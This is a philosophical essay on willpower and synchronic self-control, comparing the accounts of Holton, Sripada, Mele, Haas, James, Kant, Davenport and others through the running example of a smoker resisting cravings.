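Avoiding temptation may also take willpower. Irving gives the example of someone who deletes Facebook because she finds it too tempting. He told the University of Virginia that deleting it is hard for the very person who has reason to, because she likes Facebook. She then has to resist reinstalling it, which would take about a minute. Irving compares such strategies to levers, which increase a person's strength but are useless to someone with none.

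His experiments with Sripada and others tested whether ordinary people see it this way. Participants generally counted a plan to avoid temptation as self-control only if the person used willpower to start it or carry it through, much as readers gave the begging Mo little credit for handing over his cheese. But this doesn't show that avoidance needs willpower, because people can be wrong about how minds work. Some plans take no effort. A smoker who buys her groceries online because it is cheaper, and so never passes the tobacco counter, hasn't resisted anything. Even a deliberate plan may be easy if it is made at the right time, as when someone deletes an app on Sunday morning while disgusted with it.

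The comparison to a lever works best when the temptation is already present as one makes the plan, or when one can easily undo the plan later. It fits Odysseus less well, because he may have needed some resolve to order his crew to tie him up, but he needed none to stay tied.

Henden and Altehenger (2025), in *The Hidden Values of Resisting Temptation*, also defend direct resistance, arguing that the effort it takes has value of its own. The effort can make an activity feel more meaningful, and it can give people a kind of self-knowledge that they can't get by avoiding temptation. Their opponents argue that direct resistance is inefficient, that it doesn't make people's lives go better, and that it may even divide a person harmfully against herself. Some also think that people could get most or all of the benefits of self-control just by avoiding temptation.

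The point about self-knowledge is more convincing. A smoker who has stayed at home for six weeks knows that she can go without cigarettes there, but not whether she can refuse one from a friend, and sooner or later a friend will offer. If she has already refused several, she has some reason to believe that resisting this one will help her give up for good. Holton calls this claim Effective, and he thinks people who don't believe it have little motivation to use the willpower they have. But if she gave in, she would have some reason to doubt that she can refuse, so someone in the first week of quitting probably shouldn't go to a party to test herself.

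The claim about meaning seems less relevant to smoking. People value a mountain more for having climbed it, but few former smokers would wish their cravings had been stronger so that quitting would mean more.

### One capacity or several

The best remaining evidence for a separate capacity comes from differences between people and from changes in the same person over time. Carruthers denies that intentions have any strength of their own, but he thinks the faculty of intention can be stronger or weaker. He cites research in which the maturing of the prefrontal cortex predicted young people's capacity for self-control, and other research linking delays in this development to the symptoms of ADHD. Teenagers find it easier to keep to long-term goals as they mature, and people are worse at controlling their emotional responses after a sleepless night.

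This supports Holton against anyone who thinks that only the strength of desires and intentions matters. It isn't conclusive, because the things he wants to separate tend to change together. Sleep-deprived people have less control over their feelings, but they are also more emotional, so they have stronger feelings to control. Adolescence changes both what people want and how well they resist it. Still, it would be surprising if the parts of the brain that direct attention and inhibit movement had no independent effect on whether a smoker takes a cigarette.

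There is less reason to think that self-control comes from a single faculty. Brains Blog describes Sripada as a defender of a robust faculty of will, but his account breaks self-control down into "atoms", small units of control that people combine in different ways to stop cravings and emotions from leading to action. *The skill of self-control* (Bermúdez, 2021) treats it as a skill at turning an abstract intention, such as "don't smoke", into whatever the situation requires, such as looking away, changing the subject or going to find a drink. On this view, a smoker could be very good at resisting cigarettes at parties and hopeless at it when she is alone and bored, so there might be no single answer to how much willpower she has.

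The evidence for the mechanism Holton proposes is even weaker. The waiting experiments fit the idea that people hold out by refusing to reconsider, but they fit equally well the idea that looking at a cookie makes people want it. To tell these apart, an experimenter would have to compare people with equally strong cravings and see whether those who don't reconsider whether to give in hold out longer than those who do. Even that result wouldn't show that reconsidering makes people give in, since people who are already about to give in have a reason to start looking for excuses.

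## How an agent can oppose its own strongest desire

A smoker who expects to want cigarettes on Wednesday can prepare on Sunday, when she doesn't want any. It is harder to see what she can do on Wednesday if smoking is what she most wants by then. *Frog and Toad Lose Control* (Kennett and Smith 1996) takes this problem from a children's story about two friends who can't stop eating cookies. Frog tells Toad that they need willpower, which he explains as trying not to do something you really want to do. If he means what they *most* want to do, he seems to be asking them to want most to eat the cookies and also to want even more not to eat them.

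Henden (2008), in *What is Self-Control?*, describes a smoker called Sue, whose therapist has taught her to picture cancerous lungs whenever she feels the urge to smoke. She wants the cigarette in front of her, but thinks she has most reason not to smoke it. She pictures the lungs, the thought revolts her, and she doesn't smoke.

### The puzzle

Suppose that when the craving begins, Sue wants to smoke more than she wants anything else. The puzzle of synchronic self-control then consists of three claims:

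- If Sue most wants to do something and believes she is free to do it, she will do it, if she does anything intentionally.
- She most wants to smoke.
- She resists, and resisting is something she does intentionally.

To resist intentionally, she would have to want to resist more than she wants to smoke, which the second claim rules out. We could drop that claim and suppose that she most wants to refuse. But Sripada (2012) points out in *How is Willpower Possible?* that she will then refuse anyway, so willpower seems unnecessary. That doesn't follow, because a person having stitches may have to work at keeping still even though she most wants to. Still, people often seem to resist what they most want, and it would be surprising if they were always wrong about that.

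"Most wants" here refers to motivational strength, not to how intense the desire feels. Rejecting Davidson's claim that people want most what they judge best doesn't solve the puzzle, because the puzzle doesn't depend on any link between judging and wanting.

### Thoughts that come by themselves

Kennett and Smith reject the third claim. They think Sue does control herself, but that her doing so isn't an action.

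On Kennett and Smith's reading of the story, Frog and Toad want to be healthy more than they want immediate pleasure. But the sight and smell of the cookies are so vivid that their desire to eat another is stronger than their desire to stop. Suppose they then think of the cookies as lumps of fat, curdling in their stomachs. The thought comes from a tendency to think this way at such times, perhaps one they trained themselves to have, rather than from a desire to think it. It makes the connection between stopping and health vivid, and their desire to stop becomes stronger than their desire to eat. They can have the thought even while their strongest desire is to eat, because having it doesn't depend on wanting to.

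In Sue's case, an image of the lungs would come to mind without her trying to picture them. The motivation that opposes her craving comes from her existing desire to stay healthy, and the image enables that desire to affect what she does. She needed some motivation to go to therapy and practise, but she needs none to begin resisting at the party.

Sripada objects that resisting a craving feels like doing something. People can easily tell daydreaming from adding up two large numbers, and resisting feels more like the addition. Henden makes a related point about Sue, whose craving draws her attention to how nice a cigarette would be. Keeping her attention on the lungs therefore takes effort, and making that effort is something she does.

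Sripada also cites several dozen brain-imaging experiments in which people look at frightening or disgusting pictures. Just before each picture, they see a cue either to look passively or to regulate their response, for instance by reinterpreting the scene. More activity in a network of prefrontal regions predicts less activity in regions involved in emotion, and people report feeling less bad. Because people regulate their emotions on cue, Sripada concludes that they do it intentionally.

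This is good evidence that people can change their emotions on purpose. Kennett and Smith could accept that, because they deny only that someone can do so while most wanting to give in. The participants had agreed to follow the cues, and presumably few wanted to go on feeling disgusted, so they may have been doing what they most wanted.

A more serious problem is that their account leaves Sue dependent on happening to have the right thought. If she doesn't think of the lungs one evening, she can do nothing about it.

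### Desires that don't compete

In *Self-control, motivational strength, and exposure therapy*, Mele (2013) argues that principles like the first claim are too simple. In his example, Ann most wants to pedal her exercise bike while reading an email and listening to the radio. She does all three things intentionally, but she can't want each of them more than the other two. Mele prefers to say that people who act intentionally do, or try to do, what they are most strongly motivated to do. On this view, they can also do other things at the same time, including things they want less.

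Mele explains self-control with the example of Ian, who is watching golf on television and thinks he ought to be painting the shed. His desire to watch is stronger than his desire to paint, and he can't do both. But he can watch golf and tell himself to get up at the same time. His desire to give himself that order competes directly only with his desire not to give it, which may be very weak. So he gives the order while still doing what he most wants to do, and if he is in the habit of obeying himself, he gets up.

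Mele argues that a desire doesn't always pass on its full strength to the means of satisfying it. Ian can therefore want strongly to watch golf without being equally keen to avoid giving himself the order, even though the order threatens his viewing. He is attending to the golf, not to the prospect of withholding the order. When he thinks of giving it, he may also picture his wife's surprise at the painted shed.

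Sue can likewise picture the lungs even when she is already holding the cigarette. A weak desire to use her therapist's technique is enough, because she has hardly any desire not to use it. She already had that weak desire, but most of the motivation that overcomes the craving arises when the picture revolts her.

Sripada finds it odd to explain resistance by vividness and narrow attention, which usually explain temptation. He thinks people resist by taking a broader view. Some do, but the most patient children in Mischel's experiments mostly distracted themselves from the cookies instead.

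Henden objects that Sue might be so depressed that she no longer cares how her life goes. If self-control requires a desire to do what she has most reason to do, she can't begin to resist. Yet severely depressed people sometimes control themselves, and therapists teach them techniques for doing so. Henden suggests that an intention Sue formed earlier may keep motivating her as long as she doesn't reconsider it.

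Mele's explanation requires only a faint desire to start the process, and most depressed people still care about something. But if Sue really has lost every such desire, Henden's explanation seems better. It also fits the augmented Humean account.

### Resisting while the craving stays strongest

Sripada thinks both answers miss "full-blooded" willpower, in which a person deliberately holds out for some time without starting to give in, though giving in is her strongest desire throughout. His example is Mike, who has been terrified of dogs since a Labrador bit him as a child. Mike is at his boss's house for dinner when a large Labrador comes in and starts pawing at his legs. His strongest desire is to flee, but he stays on the sofa for several minutes until his boss takes the dog away.

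According to Sripada, Mele can explain how Mike resists his strongest desire only if Mike starts to flee and then orders himself back. Mele disagrees. A driver who is about to turn left, and most wants to, can still stop if a dog runs into the road, because it takes time to begin an action. Mele thinks a silent "Stop!" could work in the same way on someone with a cookie in his hand. But he also thinks that successful self-control changes which desire is strongest. If Mike stays put for several minutes, Mele thinks he has come to want to stay more than to flee. Sripada thinks fleeing can remain what Mike most wants the whole time.

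Sripada explains how an agent can oppose its own strongest desire by dividing the mind into two motivational systems. The deliberative system weighs reasons and produces desires in line with the person's judgement. The emotional system produces fears, cravings and hunger, often automatically, and these may persist after the person has judged that she shouldn't act on them. Willpower is an action that only the deliberative system can start, and only that system's desires influence whether it does.

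Suppose Sue's craving to smoke has a strength of 60 and her desire to refuse has a strength of 40 (the numbers are invented). If the two competed directly, she would smoke. But the craving doesn't compete with her desire to refuse when she decides whether to use willpower. That desire has to outweigh only opposing desires in the deliberative system, such as a reluctance to make the effort, with a strength of perhaps 10. So she starts to resist. She may still fail if the craving is too strong to suppress, and she may not try if she expects to fail.

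Sripada distinguishes the willpower that helps Sue refuse from the strength of her desire to refuse. Counting the power of one as part of the other is like crediting a forklift driver's desire with the power to lift the load, when the desire makes him press the button and the machine does the lifting. A drug might also weaken Sue's ability to suppress cravings without changing what she wants. If she refused on Monday and smoked after taking the drug on Tuesday, it would be wrong to say that she wanted to refuse less on Tuesday.

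The motivation that opposes Sue's craving was therefore already present, in a different part of her mind from the craving. The mechanisms that suppress cravings make up the difference between 40 and 60, without adding any motivation.

Sripada's later work on the "atoms" of self-control describes these mechanisms in more detail. A craving affects behaviour partly through a stream of brief impulses, such as a pull on attention or the start of a movement, and people block these one by one. In one laboratory task, people press a button for every letter except X. Because X is rare, pressing becomes a habit, and they have to stop themselves when an X appears. The research Sripada cites indicates that stopping is a separate process that they start on purpose. Mike's few minutes on the sofa may therefore consist of many short acts of stopping. This makes his feat less mysterious, but it also makes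 Sripada's view harder to distinguish from Mele's, because Mele accepts that people can stop themselves just before they act.

### Whether anyone has been seen to do it

Sripada's best evidence that people can act against a desire while it is still their strongest comes from exposure therapy. He describes Paul, who is so afraid of heights that he turned down his dream job because the only way to reach the office was by glass lift. In weekly sessions, Paul faces heights that keep his distress at around 70 to 80 out of 100, without trying to calm himself. After a dozen sessions, he climbs down the fire escape of a 20-storey building in a safety harness. Sripada thinks Paul's strongest desire throughout is to get away from the heights.

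Mele isn't convinced that Paul is acting against his strongest desire. Paul has changed since he refused to take a lift, and the change may be that he can now make himself want to climb down more than he wants to stop. His distress shows how bad he feels, not how strongly he is motivated to stop, especially since patients learn in therapy not to treat signs of fear as signs of danger. If one person put Paul's motivation to take the next step at 51 and his motivation not to at 49, and another reversed the numbers, we couldn't use his distress score to decide who was right.

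People's own reports may not show whether they can resist a desire. Mele cites research in which people rated their everyday desires. They acted on only 71% of the desires they had rated "irresistible" when they made no effort to resist them, and when they did try to resist, they succeeded 74% of the time.

If a desire's strength is its power to produce action, Paul's climbing down is some evidence that he most wanted to climb down, and better evidence against this is hard to find. So Sripada hasn't shown that anyone defeats a desire while it is still their strongest. But his distinction between wanting to resist a desire and being good at resisting it, which Holton also draws, doesn't depend on that claim.

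### Willpower in a bad cause

Sripada also argues that willpower works in only one direction. A dieter who wants cake more than he wants to diet may use willpower to refuse it, but no one who wants to diet more uses willpower to make himself eat cake. Sripada's account explains this easily, since it holds that only the deliberative system can start an exercise of willpower.

Mele replies with the case of Bruce, a boy who has decided to join some Cub Scouts in breaking into a neighbour's house, even though he thinks it best not to. He is frightened, but he steels himself and picks the lock. Henden denies that this is *self*-control, since Bruce is acting against what he thinks he has most reason to do, but accepts that Bruce may be using willpower. The teenager who makes himself take up smoking seems to be using willpower too.

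Mele suggests amending Sripada's account so that people can use their powers of regulation to support either a judgement or a decision. Sripada himself regards Holton's theory as a kind of divided-mind view, with resolutions in place of judgements. The amendment accounts for Bruce's case and also helps with judgement shifts. If Sue came to think at the party that one cigarette would be best, then on Sripada's original account she would have no reason-based desire to refuse. On the amended account, she could still use willpower to support the resolution she made on Sunday.

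### Several decision systems

Julia Haas agrees that the mind contains several systems, but argues in *Is Synchronic Self-Control Possible?* (2020) that, strictly speaking, nobody can act against their strongest desire. She relies on the same hardwired, habitual and deliberative systems that she uses to explain akrasia. Researchers distinguish habit from deliberation by, for example, feeding an animal a reward until it is overfull and seeing whether it still works for more. If it does, it is probably acting from habit, since deliberation would have registered that the reward is now worth less.

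Once the system likely to predict best takes control, the others can no longer affect what Sue does. Haas speaks of value instead of desire, so what Sue most wants is whatever the controlling system values most. Barring accidents, she does it.

Haas objects that Sripada gives no rule for settling conflicts between systems, so a dieter could apparently decide both to eat a pie and not to eat it. This seems unfair, because Sripada does propose that the deliberative system can suppress the emotional one but not the reverse. For Sripada, the outcome depends partly on how well this suppression works, whereas for Haas it depends on which system is likely to predict best.

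Sue's habitual system favours smoking, and her deliberative system favours refusing. At a bar where she has smoked for years, the habitual system may take control and lead her to smoke. In an unfamiliar house, the deliberative system is more likely to take control and lead her to refuse. As in Sripada's account, the motivation to refuse comes from another part of her mind, but here it doesn't have to hold back a stronger desire. None of the four accounts requires Sue to create a motive for refusing from nothing.

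Suppose Sue's habit system values smoking at 60, her deliberative system values refusing at 50, and deliberation wins because its predictions are more reliable in that situation. Haas would not say that Sue refused what she most wanted, as many people would, because Haas counts only the winning system's values. She still accepts that people can control *very strong* desires in the moment. But if the losing systems have dropped out, her account explains less well why a craving often continues to trouble someone who is successfully resisting it.

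### The cost to the rational agent

Sripada recognises that dividing the mind raises the question of whether Sue refuses the cigarette or only part of her does. He replies that nearly every action comes from part of a person's mind. When a selfish man forgets his wife's birthday, the failure is in his memory, but we attribute it to him because it reflects how little he cares. Similarly, refusing is Sue's own act if it reflects something she cares about.

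Haas's account has a further problem with instrumental rationality, which is taking appropriate means to one's ends. On the usual view, a single agent considers her ends and chooses the means to them, even when this requires overcoming her strongest desire. On Haas's account, Sue can work out through her deliberative system that smoking would defeat her purpose, but this conclusion guides her only if that system gains control. If habit gains control instead, she can't overrule it at that moment, however good her reasons.

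Haas accepts this limit and compares it to the limits on rational belief. Nobody reasons perfectly, and people who follow rules meant for perfect reasoners can do worse than people who allow for their own mistakes. Similarly, a smoker who believes she can always overrule a craving may see no harm in keeping cigarettes in a drawer.

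## Motivation that the agent creates by willing

On Sripada's account, Sue can refuse a cigarette even though her craving has a strength of 60 and her desire to refuse only 40, because part of her mind can suppress the craving. A simpler idea is that she creates additional motivation to refuse by an act of will.

### James on effort

The American psychologist and philosopher William James, in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), put this idea into a formula. He called a desire like Sue's craving the "propensity" (P), her wish to refuse the "ideal impulse" (I), and what she adds the effort (E):

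I by itself < P

I + E > P

With Sue's numbers, she needs an effort of more than 20. On an evening when the craving is only 45, an effort of slightly more than 5 is enough. James therefore thought that the size of the resistance determines how much effort a successful person makes, and he defined moral action as action "in the line of the greatest resistance".

James's evidence that effort helps the ideal and not the propensity comes mostly from how people talk. A patient who keeps quiet under the surgeon's knife says he overcame the urge to cry out, but no drunkard says he conquered his sobriety. A teenager who makes himself smoke through two weeks of nausea is an exception. James also mentions asylum patients who, with painful effort, hid their delusions long enough to pass an examination. Their success is hard to count as a victory for the moral ideal.

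James presented the formula as a description of how effort seems to us. His explanation of what effort does largely dropped the addition. He thought that any idea that fills the mind leads to action by itself, unless another idea prevents it. A strong passion crowds out every thought that might check it, so the difficulty is to keep the sensible thought in mind at all. His drunkard has an excuse for each drink: it is a new brand that he ought to try, or someone has already poured it, or it is Christmas. The one description he can't keep in mind is that this is being a drunkard. If he holds on to it through every excuse, James says, he is unlikely to remain one for long. For James, a strong-willed man keeps his attention on the unwelcome thought. This is a strain at first, but the thought gradually brings up others that support it, until it stays in mind without effort.

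If this is right, Sue's effort (E) strengthens her wish to refuse (I) by keeping her attention on her reasons for refusing, rather than adding a second force alongside it. James later added that attention isn't always enough, because people sometimes have to consent to a thought while opposing thoughts are still present. He admitted that he couldn't analyse this consent any further.

So effort is the only thing Sue might create from nothing. James asked whether it is an "independent variable", meaning that she could have made more or less of it with exactly the same thoughts in mind. The German psychologist Theodor Lipps thought she could not have. On his view, effort is just what happens when two sets of ideas block each other's effects. Sue calls the larger set "me" and the smaller one "the craving", although both are hers. James admired the simplicity of this view and saw no need for science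 to give it up.

He nevertheless believed, on ethical grounds, that effort is free, and he suggested that it may be "the one strictly underived and original contribution which we make to the world". He didn't think psychology could settle this, because it would have to measure everything that came before an effort and show that only one amount of effort could have followed. He thought even a free effort could only hold one thought in mind slightly longer or more intensely.

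### Reason's own incentive

In James's account, the ideal impulse already exists before effort helps it. Immanuel Kant, in *The Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), held that reason can also supply the motive. He thought an act has moral worth only if the moral law itself moves the person to do it, and that an inclination toward the same act isn't enough. He therefore had to explain how the mere thought of a law could move anyone.

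Kant starts from the fact that people tend to treat their own wants as if they settled what to do. When someone recognises the moral law, she sees that they don't. This limits her self-love and destroys her self-conceit, causing a pain that Kant calls humiliation. But she also sees that the law that humbled her comes from her own reason, so she feels respect for it. Her self-love had been weighing against the law, so reducing it gives the law relatively more weight. Kant counts removing an obstacle as equivalent to positive help. In Sue's example, respect works at least partly by reducing the 60.

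Kant says that reason alone produces the feeling of respect, and that respect is the only moral motive. It therefore comes from the agent herself and does not depend on outside reward. But she cannot create it by an act of will. Kant says that when he meets a humble man who is plainly more upright than he is, his mind bows whether he chooses or not.

People do choose their ends. In a later work, *The Metaphysical Elements of Ethics*, Kant argues that others can force someone to act but can't force her to have an end. A clinic could lock Sue away from cigarettes, but it couldn't make quitting her purpose. Kant defines virtue as the strength of a person's maxim, the principle she acts on, in obeying duty. We can measure this strength only by the inclinations it can overcome. A man who doesn't smoke because he is vain about his teeth isn't showing virtue, since he is only overcoming one inclination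 with another. Kant thinks everyone has the power to overcome inclination but has to acquire the strength, by contemplating the dignity of the moral law and by practice. He adds that many people who have lived long, blameless lives may just have been lucky enough to escape temptation.

*Kant's Conception of Moral Strength* (Vujošević, 2020) argues that people need moral strength to adopt principles, and not only to follow those they have already adopted, as most Kant scholars assume. Kant denied that virtue could become a habit, because a virtuous person has to adopt her principles freely in each new situation. On Vujošević's reading, she does this by disregarding her inclinations and the impressions that feed them. Someone visiting a sickroom, for instance, has to turn her attention away from the sight of blood, or her sympathy will overwhelm her and not help the patient. This reading brings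 Kant fairly close to James and sets him apart from Holton, whose smoker does best to decide once and not reconsider.

Kant's theory covers fewer cases than James's. If Sue wants to quit so that she can run upstairs, she is acting from inclination. Respect for the law could help her only if she thought she had a duty to quit. Kant might have agreed that she had such a duty, since he believed people have a duty to cultivate their powers of body and mind.

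### Ends that motivate because someone has set them

In *Will as Commitment and Resolve* (2007), Davenport extends the idea well beyond duty. He argues that the will can generate new motivation by setting new ends, and he calls this "projective motivation". Moral motivation as Kant understood it is one of its several forms.

Davenport contrasts projection with "prepurposive" desires, which people have before they set themselves any purpose. A hungry person, for example, feels the lack of food and makes eating her end because it will remove that lack. Davenport finds this model of desire in Plato and Aristotle, for whom even the pursuit of noble things is ultimately a pursuit of what would complete the person's own life. In projection, the agent recognises that something is worth pursuing, sets it as an end, and is motivated to pursue it because she has set it. A retired teacher who has never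 much liked a river might take up its defence because she thinks someone ought to, even if she felt no desire to do so beforehand and doesn't expect to be better off. According to Davenport's earlier *Self and Will*, the grounds for projecting an end can include the meaningfulness of pursuing it, as distinct from achieving it.

One of Davenport's cases is moral motivation. Kant had already criticised the view that people do their duty for the satisfaction it brings. They get that satisfaction only if they already care about doing their duty, so the satisfaction can't be what made them care. Davenport makes a similar point about happiness in general, which he thinks is mainly a by-product of pursuing other things for their own sake.

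The same reasoning applies to friendship. A man who visits his friend to improve his own life isn't much of a friend, and he will probably miss the happiness that friendship brings. Suppose the friend falls ill and the visits become dreary. Nothing about them attracts the man any more, but he keeps visiting. On Davenport's view, his commitment to his friend can itself supply the motivation.

Davenport's third case is radical evil. Some people devote themselves to ruining someone else, sacrificing much of their own comfort, and it is hard to say what lack they are trying to fill. Kant thought it offensive even to ask whether great crimes take more strength of mind than great virtues, and he compared the criminal's strength to that of a madman in a fit. But a person can pursue revenge patiently and soberly for twenty years, and it seems arbitrary to deny that this takes strength of will just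 because the end is vile.

These cases are good evidence that people often pursue things other than their own benefit, but weaker evidence that they generate the motivation by willing. The man at the bedside may just love his friend, and love doesn't have to be a felt lack. James, who had no theory of projection, also denied that people always act for pleasure, and asked who smiles for the pleasure of smiling.

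James also had a rival explanation of how an end can start to motivate people once they adopt it. He says that nobody wants the fox when calm, but people who join the hunt soon want it badly. They have deliberately put themselves where the chase will excite them, and they look forward to the pleasure of succeeding. Taking up the end does give them a new motive, but that motive comes from instinct and excitement.

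### Willpower without a resolution

Henden writes about ordinary temptation and thinks willpower is an independent source of motivation. Unlike Holton, he thinks people can use it without having made a resolution. For example, Jones has made no resolution about drinking when he is offered a drink and feels a sudden, unexpected desire to take it. He judges on the spot that he should abstain, and he refuses.

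Henden therefore defines willpower as a general ability to make a mental effort when one's own inclinations resist. A person may need this effort to reach a decision, to begin acting on it or to carry on. It can even help someone abandon a resolution. For example, a man who has resolved to stay at home because he expects to work tomorrow may remember that tomorrow is a bank holiday, and still need some effort to get out of his armchair and meet his friend. Henden also thinks that young children can have strong wills before they can regulate their behaviour by what they judge best.

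Henden argues for a separate source of motivation partly by disagreeing with R. Jay Wallace. Wallace believes that someone who gives in to a desire could have resisted it simply by choosing to, even with all her desires and thoughts the same. Henden is sympathetic, but thinks that her motivation must differ in some way between giving in and resisting. The craving captures Sue's attention when she gives in, but she regains it if she resists. He concludes that if her desires and thoughts were the same to begin with, the difference must lie in how strong her will is.

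This is a reasonable argument that something besides desire matters, but that something might be an ability rather than additional motivation. Better brakes make a car stop sooner without adding any motivation. Henden himself says that people make an effort to achieve something they desire. If so, the effort seems to draw on motivation they already have and to direct their attention so that this motivation has more influence on what they do.

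### What motivates the act of willing

Suppose Sue makes an effort of 21 and refuses. If she made it because she wanted to refuse, a desire explains her effort after all. If she made it because of an earlier act of will, we can ask what motivated that one, and so on without end. If nothing motivated her, the effort looks like an accident that happened to her.

Some defenders of the will have more or less conceded that they cannot explain it. According to William McDougall's *An Introduction to Social Psychology*, James, like many others, treats effort as an ultimate problem that nobody can resolve. Kant called the question of how a law can directly determine the will "an insoluble problem", and tried only to describe the law's effects.

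Henden tries to explain why someone might not make the effort to do what he thinks best. In his example, a friend invites Joe out for drinks, and Joe concludes that it would be best to stay in because he has work to do the next day. He is perfectly able to refuse, and he cares about doing what he has most reason to do, but he goes out anyway. Henden suggests that Joe never decides to go, and just lets his strongest desire move him. Joe chooses to let it, Henden says, instead of making the effort to stay in, because going out will be fun. But this explains Joe's choice by something he wants, and it leaves unexplained why another man with the same desires would have made the effort.

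A better reply is that some mental acts don't need a motive of their own. Someone who believes that the library closes early on Tuesdays, and that today is Tuesday, concludes that it will close early today. She doesn't first have to want to draw that conclusion, because her beliefs give her reason enough. Similarly, Sue's reasons for refusing could also be her reasons for making the effort, without a further desire or act of will.

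This stops the regress, but it doesn't explain why Sue makes the effort on Wednesday and not on Thursday, though her reasons are the same on both days. Believers in free effort can say that nothing explains it. Those who find that unsatisfying could accept a more modest theory, in which willing strengthens motivation but can't create it from nothing. A weak desire that Sue already has starts the effort, and the effort then produces much stronger motivation. Mele's golf-watcher does something like this when he orders himself off the sofa.

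### Whether one could will motivation for anything

If Sue can motivate herself by willing it, perhaps she can do so for any end, such as counting her kitchen tiles every night for a year. In that case, what she devotes her life to seems arbitrary. If she can do so only for some ends, then something other than her will determines which ones.

This is not much of a problem for James or Henden. For James, effort can only support an option that the person already sees as a real possibility. Henden allows people to use willpower for any desire, good or bad, but they must have the desire.

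Davenport can't say this, because he thinks people can project ends that no earlier desire supports. Harry Frankfurt, whose work on caring Davenport discusses at length, argued that our decisions would be arbitrary, and our wills too empty to be autonomous, unless there were limits to what each of us can care about. In Frankfurt's view, we discover these limits rather than choose them. Davenport rejects this argument in a later essay, *Norm-Guided Formation of Cares Without Volitional Necessity*, and defends our freedom to care about different things than we do.

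Davenport replies that some things are worth caring about even if no one cares about them, and that these values give people rational grounds for setting new ends. Sue might be able to make the tiles her end, but she would have no good reason to. Radical evil fits this reply, provided that the grounds limit only which ends it is *reasonable* to project. People would usually still have many worthy ends to choose from, and the teacher might have no decisive reason to defend a river rather than volunteer at a hospice. That doesn't seem worrying, since people choosing between good careers are in much the same position. The reply won't persuade anyone who doubts that such values exist.

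People also probably have less power than the objection supposes. Someone who decides to count her tiles can probably do it for a few nights, but few people could make themselves *care* how many there are just by deciding to. The augmented Humean account can explain the counting by her intention alone.

### Whether a desire to be resolute would do the same work

If Sue has a standing desire to be resolute with a strength of 25, it will raise her motivation to refuse from 40 to 65, and she will refuse. An effort of will with a strength of 25 would have the same effect. Since many people want to be resolute, it isn't obvious why we should also believe in a special power of willing.

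Henden argues that a general desire to do what one has most reason to do is neither necessary nor sufficient. To show that it isn't necessary, he uses the example of Sue, who is severely depressed. But he thinks an earlier intention keeps her going, so her case supports belief in intentions, not in newly created motivation. He argues that the desire isn't sufficient because Joe goes out one evening even though his general desire is no weaker than usual. A Humean can reply that Joe's desire to see his friend is stronger than usual. The example rules this out only if we assume that his general desire is still the stronger of the two, which the Humean denies.

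James would point out that effort seems to adjust to what each temptation requires, whereas a standing desire should stay much the same. But a standing desire of 25 would also be enough for Sue to resist every craving below 65, and refusing might well feel easy on some nights and hard on others. To tell effort from a standing desire, we would need two evenings on which each of Sue's desires was as strong as on the other and only her effort differed. James thought nobody would ever be able to make such measurements.

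Davenport has a better answer, because a desire to be resolute only helps people who already have something to be resolute about. It might keep the teacher working on her river, but it can't explain why she took up that cause. She may have gone looking for a cause because she wanted a meaningful life. But if she defends the river only for that reason, she doesn't yet care about the river, and she is unlikely to find the work very meaningful until she does. The Humean has to explain how she comes to care about it for its own sake.

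Kant suggests one way this could happen. He says that nobody can love another person by deciding to, but that someone who often does good to others, and sees it succeed, will eventually come to really love them. The teacher might come to care about the river in the same way, after a year of taking water samples and arguing with the council. Her new motive would result from an end she set herself, but only indirectly, through the work. For the first few months, she would need some other motive.

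## Whether persistence requires self-supplied motivation

The retired teacher who takes up the defence of a river before she cares about it needs motivation that she doesn't yet have. A smoker whose craving is stronger than her wish to refuse may seem to be in the same position. Someone who thinks that such people must supply the missing motivation themselves could argue as follows:

- A person persists when she keeps pursuing a goal although her present desires, taken together, favour something else.
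- Whatever she does intentionally, some motivation that she has at the time moves her to do it.
- When she persists, the motivation she already has for the goal is weaker than her motivation against it.
- So she must add some motivation for the goal herself.

Suppose again that Sue's craving has a strength of 60 and her desire to refuse has a strength of 40. If she refuses, she must have had more than 20 units of additional motivation to do so, and Sue herself seems to be the only possible source.

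### Problems with the argument

The argument covers only some of what people call persistence. Holton's early-morning runner has run for years without missing a morning, and on most mornings he has no desire to do otherwise. If persisting required a contrary desire, he would have stopped persisting once running became easy, and it would be odd to say that he did. So the argument can show at most that people must supply motivation when they persist against temptation.

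Sue needs some motivation at the party, since she refuses intentionally, but it needn't be a desire she has that evening. If intentions can move people directly, as Holton argues in *How Is Strength of Will Possible?*, comparing Sue's two desires leaves out some of the motivation she already has. In a loose sense she supplied that motivation herself by making the resolution, but she did so on Sunday, when she wanted to quit and had no craving to outweigh.

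Even if her existing motivation is too weak, it doesn't follow that she adds to it herself. She could step outside, away from the smoke, and her craving might fall from 60 to 35. A friend could add motivation by betting her £50 that she won't last the evening. If Sripada is right that people can suppress cravings, a desire of 40 may be enough without any addition. Stepping outside takes some motivation too, but Mele's golf-watcher example suggests that a weak desire is enough for a small step that meets little opposition.

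The argument is about amounts of motivation, so it supports only the idea that an act of will must produce some motivation. Sue may wholeheartedly endorse her desire for health while it has a strength of 40, and endorsing it doesn't raise it to 61. Another smoker's dread of her mother's scorn might have a strength of 70 even though she despises that dread. A further motive of 21 could close the gap in Sue's case whether it came from a bet, a love of running or Davenport's projective motivation. A different argument is needed to show that persistence requires motives that people endorse or motives independent of outside reward.

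### Four people who keep going

The runner persists without any act of will, but it is less clear whether he shows strength of will. Holton thinks he does. On the definition used here, it seems to depend on whether he is tempted to skip the run. If it is sleeting and he would much rather stay in bed, but habit gets him out anyway, he keeps his resolution despite the desire it was meant to withstand. If he wakes up looking forward to his run, he has no such desire.

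Suppose a woman who hates her job at a call centre resolves to stay for a year because the pay will clear her debts. She expects to want to walk out, and on most days she does. If she stays, she seems to show strength of will, although she would leave at once if the pay stopped. Leaving then wouldn't be weak-willed, because she would have lost her reason for staying. A colleague who turns up only because he wants the money also persists in the job, but he has no resolution to keep.

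Henden mentions a smoker who keeps no cigarettes in the house because she knows she couldn't resist one after her morning coffee. Suppose she locks her cigarettes in a safe with a timer instead, and spends the next morning trying to prise it open. Her plan is keeping her from smoking, but she is no longer persisting. Locking the cigarettes away may have taken a strong will, if she found it hard to part with them. If she knows how to open the safe and leaves it shut, she is resisting in the ordinary way, and the safe makes it a little easier.

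Harry Frankfurt was interested in people who can't bring themselves to do something they have the power and skill to do. His example in *The importance of what we care about* (1982) is Martin Luther's "I can do no other". Luther cared too much to do otherwise. As *Volitional Necessity and Volitional Shift* points out, this was neither a logical nor a causal impossibility, since Luther knew that in one sense he was able to do otherwise. In *Taking Ourselves Seriously* (2005), Frankfurt adds that people can't start or stop loving something just by choosing to. So Luther presumably endorsed what moved him, but he didn't produce it by an act of will. If he had resolved to stand firm and was badly frightened, he also showed strength of will.

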